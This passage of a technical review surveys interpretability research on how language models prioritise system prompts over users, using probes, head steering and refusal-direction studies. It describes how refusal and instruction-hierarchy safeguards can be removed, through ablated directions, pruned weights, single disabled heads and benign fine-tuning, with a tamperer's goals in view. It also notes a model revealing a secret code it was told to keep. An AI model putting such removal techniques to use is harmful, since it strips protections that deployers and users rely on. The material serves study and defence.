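Ignoring the threshold, a head is left unselected when $\phi_{\text{sys}}$ is at least as large as $\phi_{\text{user}}$. If $\phi_{\text{sys}}$ is also zero or more, the change can't be negative, because $\gamma_+$ is larger than $\gamma_-$. Steering such a head directly strengthens the disobedient word or leaves it unchanged, so V-Steer excludes many of the heads where its edit would backfire. The test confirms that this selection works, but a head that this edit can't use could still matter for obedience.

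Degenerate replies were about 14 times as common with all heads as with the selected heads, but they were rare in both cases. If each of the four settings used all 1,200 cases of *Control Illusion*, the rates correspond to about 1 degenerate reply in 4,800 with the selected heads and 14 in 4,800 with all heads.

Zeng and colleagues never state what share of heads V-Steer selects, which is the most important number for judging localization. If it selected 20 of the 1,024 heads, the test would be strong evidence that a few heads have most of the influence. If it selected 600, the test would show that most heads have most of the influence.

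V-Steer may affect a large share of the model's attention heads. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B share 256 sets of value vectors, four heads to a set, and V-Steer edits a set if it flags any of the four. If it flagged a tenth of the heads at random, it would edit about a third of the sets, and if it flagged a quarter, it would edit about two thirds. Flagged heads may well fall in the same sets, which would lower these figures, but the share of sets edited is always at least as large as the share of heads flagged.

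In four settings, steering a random half of the heads achieved 67% to 79% of the improvement from steering all of them. If only three or four heads had much influence, the results would vary widely depending on how many of those heads each half included. The similarity of the results also suggests that many heads each contribute a little, unless all four runs used the same half.

V-Steer also selects heads separately for each prompt, so its success doesn't require a fixed set. The overall pattern of selected heads looked nearly the same when Zeng and colleagues added a sentence insisting on the system's rule, which suggests some stability, at least when the wording changes slightly. They leave it to future work to determine whether the heads form a stable circuit for role priority.

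The researchers also tried using the model's attention to locate the two conflicting instructions. They split the heads of one layer into two groups according to where the heads attended, and treated the passage each group attended to most as one of the instructions. On short rules in Llama-3.1-8B, compliance reached only 34.2%, compared with 82.9% when the researchers marked the whole system message and the whole user message. If the layer had contained one clear group of heads for the deployer's text and another for the user's, the procedure should have come much closer to 82.9%.

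### The missing removal test

Like Wen and colleagues' patches, V-Steer makes a disobedient model comply, but it doesn't test whether removing heads would make an obedient model disobey. Apparently nobody has yet published an experiment that removes a set of heads, measures how much system prompt obedience drops, and compares that with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

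Amplifying heads is a poor guide to what removing them would do. In the jailbreak experiments of *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, fully removing carefully chosen heads made models comply with fewer jailbreaks and mostly left their handling of harmless instructions intact. Halving or doubling the output of heads that the removal tests had identified as important had weak and inconsistent effects. These experiments tested jailbreak compliance, not system prompt obedience, but they show that removing heads can reveal a model's dependence on them when scaling their output does not.

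Comparing suspect heads with random heads takes some care if the suspect set is large, because the two sets can overlap. Copying heads make up more than half of the heads in 17 layers of Pythia-2.8B, so when Wang drew a random set from the same layers, it inevitably included many of them, 222 in total. Removing this random set destroyed 90.5% of the copying ability, while removing equally many heads from outside the copying set had little effect. With the overlapping set as the only control, the copying heads would have looked hardly more important than random ones. A removal test of V-Steer's selection would face the same difficulty if V-Steer selects more than half of the heads in some layers.

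Searching only attention heads could also miss part of the mechanism. In Wen and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-4B, patching the feed-forward output at layer 24 worked as well as patching the attention output, so feed-forward blocks may contribute substantially to turning the retailer's rule into a refusal to discuss tax returns.

A removal test would also need a model that usually obeys its system prompt, such as Gemma 4 31B. The three models that Zeng and colleagues steered on *Control Illusion* obey theirs too rarely for the test to show a large drop.

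## How does a model represent who is speaking and whose instruction wins?

To put the retailer's rule ahead of a customer's request, a model must track which text came from the retailer and select which of two conflicting instructions to follow. Even if hundreds of attention heads contribute to this, they could all write their results into the same direction of the residual stream. Deleting that direction might then end system prompt control, much as deleting one direction can end refusal in many models. Researchers have looked for such a direction in how models represent the speaker's role, the speaker's authority and the outcome of the conflict.

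### Role probes

Roles are hard to probe because tags and style usually go together. Text in user tags is mostly questions and requests, and text in assistant tags sounds like an assistant, so a probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn either the tags or the style. To separate the two, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, took 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of five roles: system, user, tool, assistant and the model's own reasoning. Because the words were the same in all five versions, the probe could distinguish the versions only by how the tags affected the activations of the words inside them. The probe gives each token a probability for each role.

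Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the probe assigned the model's reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning. Without any tags, that probability was 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, it was again 85%, and the probe assigned the same text only a 2% probability of being the user's.

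The result held in four models and 200 real conversations. The table shows how the probes classified the users' messages, first in their correct tags and then in tool tags.

| Model | "User" probability, user tags | "User" probability, tool tags | "Tool" probability, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
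| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong tag lowered the "user" probability by only 3 to 12 points. By this measure, a model's representation of the speaker depends more on the style of the text than on its tag.

The model seems to identify system prompts by their position, as it identifies the other roles by style. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, scrambled the order of the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. The probe gave that prompt about a 5% probability of being system text, but gave untagged text at the start a probability close to 100%. The probe could not have learned this reliance on position from its training data, where every role appeared at the same positions. The test covers only gpt-oss-20b, and Ye and colleagues caution that training on system prompts differs a lot between models.

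The balance between the "system" and "user" probabilities also predicted whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the system prompt or the user in 160 conflicts from *Control Illusion*, with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) The retailer's prompt may therefore get part of its influence from coming first and reading like a system prompt. The retailer would not notice this, because its prompt normally does both.

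### What the tag still does

The probe results don't establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the model has no internal boundary between roles. The probe was trained on web text whose style gave no clue to the role, so training didn't require it to separate the effect of a tag from the effect of style. The probe may combine a direction that responds only to tags with one that responds to both tags and style, in which case a strong style could outweigh the tag in the probe's output. A probe trained on user-style text in both user and tool tags would show whether the tag can still be read separately from style.

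The models' behaviour suggests that it does. *How Language Models Choose Sides* tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. In the main condition, one instruction was in the system message and the other in the user's. In a control condition, both were in a single user message. The effect of the system message is then

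$$\Delta = P(\text{system instruction wins}) - P(\text{same instruction wins when it comes first in one user message})$$

The models followed three patterns.

| Effect of using the system message | Models, with $\Delta$ in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More obedience | Gemma 4 31B (+45), gpt-oss-20b (+20), Gemma 4 E4B (+19) |
| Little difference | Gemma 3 27B (+2), Gemma 4 E2B (−3) |
| Less obedience | Qwen2.5-7B (−15), Llama-3.3-70B (−26), Llama-3.1-8B (−29) |

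Gemma 3's chat template has no system role and pastes the system prompt into the user's turn, so the lack of an effect there is expected. The result for gpt-oss-20b matters most because its probe seemed to ignore tags, yet the model followed an instruction 20 points more often when the instruction came in a system message. The Llama and Qwen models followed the instruction less often when it came in a system message, perhaps because the user's instruction gains weight when it is the only one next to the task.

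Other work finds that roles affect more than style. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that changing only the role tag around identical content affects how often models explicitly flag errors. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) identified internal coordinates that mark a message as the model's own. Copying them into a user's message made the model claim that message. Two models had these coordinates even though their templates add no special formatting to the model's own turns, so in those two models the coordinates cannot simply reflect formatting tokens. But 12 of the 25 models lacked these coordinates, so whether a role has a compact internal marker seems to depend on the model.

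### Reading the outcome before the reply

Besides recognising who is speaking, a model must resolve conflicts between instructions. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025), who later co-wrote the V-Steer study, looked for the outcome of such conflicts in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using 120,000 prompts with contradictory rules. In some, the system prompt contradicted the user. The rest placed both rules in the user's message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority. At each layer, a probe used the activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether the reply would follow the first party, the second or neither. Its performance rose steeply up to about layer 10 of 32, and the AUC exceeded 0.89 for every kind of conflict.

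Some of that success may come from recognising the rule. If a model nearly always prefers English to French, a probe can predict the outcome of a language conflict without detecting any decision. Zeng's study has no baseline for such shortcuts, but *How Language Models Choose Sides* measured how well they predict the outcome. On Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier that knew only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which side had which rule was right 80% of the time, averaged over the two outcomes, while the best probe of the activations reached 97%. The figures were 75% and 95% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 77% and 93% for gpt-oss-20b. The activations therefore hold information about which side will win that the description of the prompt does not, and it adds 16 to 20 points of accuracy.

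Probes trained to predict whether the system prompt wins seem to read mostly local signals, each tied to a kind of instruction and a place in the prompt, rather than one general signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of instruction and tested on another were right 50% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing, compared with 68% within a category. In gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 56% and 65%. Probes trained at the end of the system prompt also failed at other positions.

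Zeng also compared the directions that the probes learned. The direction for system-user conflicts was almost at right angles to those for the CEO, the journal and the majority, which resembled one another. Zeng infers that the model represents the system prompt's rank separately from social authority. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, because *How Language Models Choose Sides* used three standard methods to fit probes to the same outcome in the same activations and also got directions that were far from parallel. Their average cosine similarities were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Zeng used one method throughout, so the contrast is probably real, but the three social framings share a layout as well as a kind of authority, and the layout may explain why their directions are similar.

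The two kinds of conflict also differ in how the instructions influence the first word of the reply. Using direct logit attribution, Zeng found that the system prompt's rule contributed at least as much to the chosen word as the user's in 6.5% of system-user conflicts, while the majority's rule contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0% of majority-minority conflicts. The two rules pushed in opposite directions in a quarter of the system-user conflicts, which suggests that the model detected the conflict, but the system prompt's rule prevailed in only 10.9% of those.

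### Authority over facts

The best tests of whether authority is a single removable signal are about which claims a model accepts. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models trivia questions with a wrong answer endorsed by either a "verified source" or a user who claimed expertise. For each endorsement, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation without it from the average with it. The two directions were almost parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99. If they were one signal, removing either should have had the same effect.

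| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with the wrong source | Change in agreement with the wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and gpt-oss, removing each direction mainly affected its own kind of endorsement. The effects were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user as much as removing the user direction did. In OLMo-2, removing a control direction for the general assistant persona worked as well as removing the source direction, so that result cannot be attributed to authority. In Gemma 4, a related authority direction showed whether an endorsement was present but did not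 reliably affect whether the model accepted it. Kumar and Chopra detected no loss of accuracy on general knowledge or mathematics after removing authority directions, but their tests were small and could have missed a loss of 6 to 14 points.

Such directions may not even work for the same kind of authority on a different topic. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, presented false claims, for instance that grass is purple, either as definite or as an unverified rumour. They found the direction $s$ that separates the two framings and gave the rumour prompt the definite prompt's position along it:

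$$h'_{\text{rumour}} = h_{\text{rumour}} + (s \cdot h_{\text{definite}} - s \cdot h_{\text{rumour}})\,s$$

They also made the opposite swap and repeated both swaps at eight layers. Together, the two swaps closed 68% of the gap in how often Qwen accepted the claim, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions closed almost none. Each percentage is the sum of both swaps' effects, so a complete exchange would score 200%, and one direction accounts for at most about a third of the effect.

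When the researchers applied the direction found on colour questions to questions about what objects are made of, it closed 9% of the gap, while a direction found on the object questions themselves closed 57%. In another test, using facts about states and countries, probes detected authority almost perfectly across topics, but changing the authority signal at any single layer shifted the model's choices by less than 4 points.

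A model could well handle accepting a claim and following an instruction separately. Still, these experiments make it less likely that a model has a single, general authority signal, which someone could find using trivia questions and delete to stop the model from following the retailer's instructions.

### Steering toward the system prompt

Zeng tried to make models defer more to the system prompt, drawing on the deference they show to a majority. The steering vector was the average activation in majority-minority conflicts minus the average in system-user conflicts. When the system prompt required at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user required fewer than two, strong steering produced a reply with 20. When Zeng swapped the rules, so that the system prompt required fewer than two, the steered reply contained 339. Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction following regardless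 of who gives the instruction.

Even that may be too strong a claim. The evidence consists of a few example prompts, the second reply was a single phrase repeated, and a random vector of the same length also shortened replies in a test of word limits. Some of the apparent compliance could just be damage to the text. The choice of vector may also be a problem, since it captures the difference between two prompt layouts rather than between obeying and disobeying.

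*How Language Models Choose Sides* had more success by deriving its directions from the outcomes. For each of four conflicts (JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word), the researchers trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to tell replies that followed the system prompt from replies that followed the user. They averaged the four probe directions $\theta_c$ and rescaled the result to length 1:

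$$\bar\theta = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\theta_c}{\left\lVert \sum_{c=1}^{4}\theta_c \right\rVert}$$

Adding this vector at layer 12 raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% of coherent replies. At a somewhat lower strength, it achieved 39.5%, while the four directions averaged to make it achieved between 11% and 26% individually. Presumably each probe captures both something specific to its own rule and something the four conflicts share, and averaging emphasises the shared part. The direction that best separated the two outcomes gave little control over them, reaching only 15.6% compliance and causing refusals and repetition.

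For lists and for greetings, steering with the average direction made the system prompt's rule win in more than 65% of cases, whichever rule it contained. A vector that merely favoured bullet points couldn't have done that. In the JSON conflict, the system prompt's rule won 85% of the time when it asked for plain English, but hardly ever when it asked for JSON. The tense conflict was also one-sided, so in half the conflicts the vector may just favour one kind of output. Because the system prompt always came first, the successes could equally well be explained by the vector making the model follow the first instruction. Steering the control prompts, which put both rules in one user message, would separate these explanations.

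The causal result covers one model and four conflicts over format and style. The researchers leave open whether it extends to rules about content or safety, such as the retailer's topic limit. Like Wen and colleagues' patches and V-Steer, the vector made a disobedient model comply. This does not show that pushing in the opposite direction would make an obedient model ignore its system prompt.

### Imitating a prompt with one direction

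Another approach is to measure everything that a prompt does to the activations and see how simple a substitute can be. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models on the same reply with and without an instruction in the prompt and subtracted the activations token by token. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. Ordinary steering, which adds the same vector everywhere, misses this pattern. They therefore trained a replacement that uses one direction $z$ per layer but adjusts its strength to each token:

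$$h'_i = h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)\; z$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The next table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly replies expressed a persona such as a sycophant. The replies were kept as coherent as prompted ones.

| Model | Prompt | One direction at one layer | One direction at every layer |
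|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 66.8 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 74.7 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onward, the replacement for the sycophancy prompt matched that prompt's effect on the activations more closely than other sycophancy prompts did. A persona prompt can thus work much like a single direction, provided that the direction is applied throughout the network rather than at one layer.

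Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. When trained to produce the right output instead of to match activations, the replacement came within 4 points of prompting or slightly beat it in three models, but in Gemma 2 9B it followed 71.9% of instructions, compared with 85.7% for the prompt. For several types of instruction, a single direction barely reproduced the prompt's effect on the activations. A fixed direction also cannot express a detail that varies, such as the number of sections, which some instructions contain.

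The retailer's system prompt contains both a persona, the helpful shop assistant, and a rule that depends on a particular list of products. The persona is probably easier to copy or cancel with a simple change. But Heyman and Vandeputte did not test prompts that a user contradicts. Their results, like Wen and colleagues' patch confined to eight dimensions, show that a prompt's effect can be compact, but not that its priority over the user's instructions is compact.

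### When the model reasons in writing

All these experiments assume that the decision about which instruction to follow is in the activations before the reply begins, or that a fixed change to them can substitute for it. A reasoning model may instead resolve the conflict in the text it writes before answering. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide this work into three stages: identifying the instructions in the context, resolving conflicts between them, and carrying out the result in the answer. In the retailer's case, a model could overlook the topic rule, notice it but rank the request for tax advice higher, or rank the two correctly and give tax advice anyway.

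To see where models fail, Kariyappa and Suh lengthened conflicts from *IHEval* by inserting up to eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting message. They then had a language model read the reasoning behind each disobedient answer and label the first stage that went wrong. The most common failure varied with the model, the type of rule and the length of the conversation. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly ranked the instructions wrongly when the conflicting message came immediately, but mostly overlooked the system prompt's rule after a longer conversation. On safety rules, it usually identified the relevant instructions but ranked them wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reached the right decision on safety rules but then broke them in its answer. In one example, a model reasoned that it must not reveal a secret code, then revealed it while translating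 its system prompt into pseudocode.

A model that overlooks a rule may still have access to it. In a separate test, Gemma 4 31B was told to answer only in English, and a user then asked it to rewrite its last reply in French. It obeyed the rule 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. Yet when asked whether the request conflicted with its instructions, the same model was almost always right. Having models check and rewrite their own drafts cut violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99%, though the method helped less against attackers who adapted to it.

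Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of a model's internal computation. Kariyappa and Suh treat it as a clue to the failure, not as a reliable record, and a model may settle a conflict without writing anything about it. But the reasoning also affects later output, because once the model has written that the topic rule comes first, attention heads can draw on that sentence for every later token. Control then depends on the generated text as well as the layers, and has no single site. This is consistent with the weak effect Wen and colleagues found when they patched a single token after Qwen3-4B had reasoned first.

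System prompt control can be easy to break even if it has no single location in the model. The answer obeys the system prompt only if all three stages succeed, so damage to any one of them is enough. For example, an altered copy of the retailer's model might correctly write that it may discuss only garden tools, and then fill in the tax return anyway.

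## Is refusal, which can be removed, a good guide to system prompt obedience?

A chatbot that refuses to help with a burglary and a retailer's assistant that refuses to help with a tax return look alike from the outside. Researchers know far more about the first kind of refusal, including how easily someone with the weights can remove it. Their findings might seem to apply to system prompts too, partly because some papers define jailbreaks in terms of system prompt obedience. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on many-tier hierarchies, describe a jailbreak as a user's attempt to override a system instruction to be safe, and McCauley and colleagues also treat jailbreaks as failures of the instruction hierarchy.

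But a model can refuse without any system instruction. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, Llama-2-chat refused every harmful question even with no safety prompt. Evidence about refusal therefore applies to system prompts only by analogy, and only to the extent that the two mechanisms are similar.

### From one direction to several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in many open chat models depends on one direction in the residual stream. Removing that direction made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refuse far fewer, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. The direction is therefore necessary for refusal and can also induce it, and no one has shown both for a component of system prompt control.

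*Minionese* (2026) summarises two later studies, both from 2025, that found more structure. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, any of which can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, which can be read at the end of the user's request, and for refusal, which can be read just before the reply. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

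The retailer needs to know whether refusals for reasons other than harm use the same mechanism. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals to assist with crimes, give professional advice, answer incomplete questions and do things the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any one of the directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording, such as whether the model reminded the user that it isn't human or warned about illegality. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that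 directions for missing knowledge and for safety changed the reason a model gave for refusing.

Removing directions revealed more of a difference. Without the safety direction, the models gave few safety refusals, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were people. In a pooled test on Gemma, removing any single category's direction reversed at most 14% of refusals, while removing a direction shared by all 11 categories reversed 81%. The single-category figures are lower than the drop in safety refusals would suggest, so it's unclear how much of the mechanism is specific to each category. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into features, and found a small core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal and a long tail tied to particular topics or styles.

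None of the 11 categories covers refusals required by a system prompt. If the retailer's model uses the shared core to decline tax questions, removing the core could end the topic limit even though the model still reads and ranks the rule correctly. If it uses other features, the limit might remain, as many of the non-safety refusals did. No published experiment seems to have removed refusal from a model and tested whether the model still follows a topic rule.

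### How many weights carry safety?

A direction describes activations, and many or few of the weights may contribute to it. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama 2's chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks, and estimated that these make up about 3% of the total. Removing them raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90% and did little harm to general ability.

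Two other studies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model give much smaller figures. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that disabling one attention head, which changes 0.006% of the parameters, led the model to answer 16 times as many harmful requests. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) gives 0.19%, with compliance reaching 53%. The estimates differ by a factor of 500 because each is the size of a set of parameters found with a different search method and causing a different amount of damage.

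*SafeEvo* (2026) extends the claim to models that have only been pre-trained, which refused 15% to 48% of harmful requests. Removing a circuit with under 1% of the parameters cut the refusal rate to below 1%. Each circuit refused every harmful request when run on its own, though that alone doesn't show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

If safety has a fixed location in the weights, different sets of harmful questions should lead to the same place. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with ten datasets and four published search methods. For each method and model, they compared the ten resulting sets of weights, $S_0$ to $S_9$, by dividing the number of weights in all ten by the number in at least one:

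$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

A value of 1 would mean identical sets. Three methods produced values between 0.28 and 0.72 in most cases, with one as low as 0.01. When the researchers excluded weights that also matter for ordinary tasks, the values fell to between 0.001 and 0.37. They couldn't reproduce the results of the fourth method, which looks for whole layers.

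Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. Still, the overlaps are low but well above chance. One method's sets, each with 1% of the weights, overlapped by 0.29 in Llama 2, whereas ten random sets of that size would have practically no weights in common. The sets do seem to share a core, but its boundary depends on the questions used to find it.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a different kind of safety region, in the main directions along which safety or alignment training had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. Further training along these directions was unusually effective at improving mathematics when the data was mathematical, and at increasing harmfulness when the data was harmful. Removing the directions from an update trained on mixed data reduced both usefulness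 and harmfulness. Any training along these directions therefore appears to have a large effect, so they don't seem to be specific to safety.

Results for attention heads conflict. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, switched off up to 20 heads thought to carry refusal and changed at most one refusal in each of three models. But Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, report that intervening on eight heads raised compliance with normally refused requests from 0% to over 95%. Both studies included Llama-3-8B, so the disagreement probably comes from which heads they chose and how they intervened on them.

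Even a correct list of safety-critical weights may be of limited use for protecting a model. Wei and colleagues found that freezing these weights protected the model only against small changes, and they suggest that further training may create new pathways around the frozen weights.

### Harmless training that weakens refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusal. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them and answer anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested which happens in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, three times on each of five harmless datasets. Adding a mixture-of-experts model and some runs that retrained all the weights brought the total to 138 fine-tuned models.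 They counted refusal as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

How much refusal weakened depended heavily on the type of training data. Of two datasets of general instructions with helpful answers, one weakened refusal in all 21 runs on the seven models and the other in 18 of 21, and compliance rose by a median of 22 points for each. A dataset of coding instructions weakened refusal in 15 of 21 runs, with a median rise of 15 points. Mathematics word problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, but the mathematics problems raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Results also varied by chance, with differences of up to 26 points between runs with the same model and data. When all the weights of two models were retrained on the three instruction datasets, compliance reached 41% to 84%.

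To test whether the models still recognised harm, the researchers trained probes on each original model and applied them, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. At each place they measured how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were,

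$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

where $\mu$ is an average score and $\sigma$ the pooled standard deviation. A retention of 1 means that the original probe separates the two kinds of request as well as before.

At the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the reply, median retention was 0.87 where refusal had held and 0.38 where it had weakened. The table gives the ranges for the seven main models, excluding runs that retrained all the weights.

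| Model | Harmful compliance before | After, refusal weakened | After, refusal held | Retention just before the reply, refusal weakened | Retention just before the reply, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% | 0.27–0.34 | 0.89–1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% | 0.44–0.53 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% | 0.44–0.49 | 0.69–0.96 |
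| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% | 0.33–0.37 | 0.42–0.94 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% | 0.20–0.45 | 0.46–0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% | 0.7–11.1% | 0.35–0.49 | 0.51–0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 |

In every model, retention just before the reply was lower in every run that weakened refusal than in any run that didn't. The pattern also held for individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, a request for help robbing a bank scored 1.02 just before the original Llama model's reply. After training on general instructions, the request scored 0.52 and the model complied. After training on mathematics problems, it scored 1.01 and the model refused.

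This suggests that the model still recognises harm but has partly lost the link from recognition to action. Several other findings support this interpretation. Yin and colleagues found strong traces of refusal features in the middle layers even when a jailbreak had succeeded. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a small amount of harmless training raised a Llama 3 model's compliance with harmful requests to 75%, while two other learned abilities declined much less. It proposes that the route from recognising harm to refusing is unusually fragile.

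Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, since their evidence comes from probes. The activations just before the reply also change for reasons unrelated to harm. A probe for request length lost separation there too, with a median retention of 0.58 where refusal had weakened and 0.72 where it had held. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered part of what the old ones missed, reaching 0.67 where refusal had weakened, so some of the information had moved rather than disappeared. On requests from unfamiliar sources, retention at the end of the request was 0.84 where refusal had weakened, below the near-perfect main result.

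### A fixed response and an open-ended one

Refusal is a good guide to system prompt obedience only if the two are alike in where they come from, what triggers them, what they produce and what else breaks when they are removed.

Refusal and system prompt obedience have similar origins. Developers typically teach the instruction hierarchy through dedicated training, as Zeng and colleagues note, and refusal also seems to form mostly after pre-training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced both refusal and moral understanding through the training of OLMo-3, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The directions for moral content had settled by the end of pre-training, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their final pre-trained form. The pre-trained model's nearest equivalent of a refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155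 to the chat model's refusal direction, about twice the upper limit expected by chance. However, *SafeEvo* found refusal circuits in pre-trained models, which suggests that later training may have more to build on than this low similarity implies.

Refusal and system prompt obedience respond to different things. A request for help with a burglary is harmful whatever the system prompt contains, but a tax question is off limits only because the retailer's prompt makes it so. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal depends mainly on a narrow signal of harm, and that about three quarters of its causal input lies outside the directions for moral content. The causal test used 42 matched pairs of requests in that one model, and refusal in Llama appeared to draw on moral content more broadly. No such signal can be fixed in advance for system prompt obedience. Kariyappa and Suh give the example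 of an email that is data in one context, while the same text in another context is an instruction that breaks the system prompt. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) likewise treats obedience as a reasoning task.

Refusals also begin more uniformly than replies that obey a system prompt. One stock opening can serve for almost any refusal, and *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) found that in six Qwen models the feed-forward blocks contribute strongly to refusal just as the answer begins. Obeying a system prompt may mean replying in French, using bullet points or playing a shop assistant, and these replies share no common opening. According to *SAIF* (2025), a single internal feature can't adequately represent even one instruction, so steering a model to follow it takes a set of features. *MulDimIF* (2025) found that gains from training models to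 follow instructions came mainly from changes to the attention modules. That study looked at changed weights and the Qwen study at activations, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to expect refusal and system prompt obedience to depend on the same parts of a model.

After comparing the two instructions, a model might still use the same compact signal to represent that the system prompt takes priority, whatever the rule. The averaged direction in *How Language Models Choose Sides* may have captured part of such a signal. But that evidence comes from conflicts between instructions, and the refusal direction adds nothing to it because refusal doesn't require comparing instructions.

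### Losing the priority and keeping the skill

A tamperer loses little by removing refusal, because ordinary tasks don't require it. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and left moral judgment essentially unchanged. But system prompt obedience includes the ability to follow instructions at all, which a tamperer wants to keep. McCauley and colleagues distinguish instruction following (whether a model satisfies a given instruction) from the instruction hierarchy. A tamperer would want to remove only the priority of the system role.

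The ability can exist without the priority, as it largely did in the three open models in *Control Illusion*. A model that lost only the priority might behave much like them, answering customers competently but ignoring the retailer whenever the two disagreed. But the ability and the priority may be hard to separate in a model that has both. For example, the vector that Zeng used to steer a model toward the system role seemed to strengthen instruction following in general.

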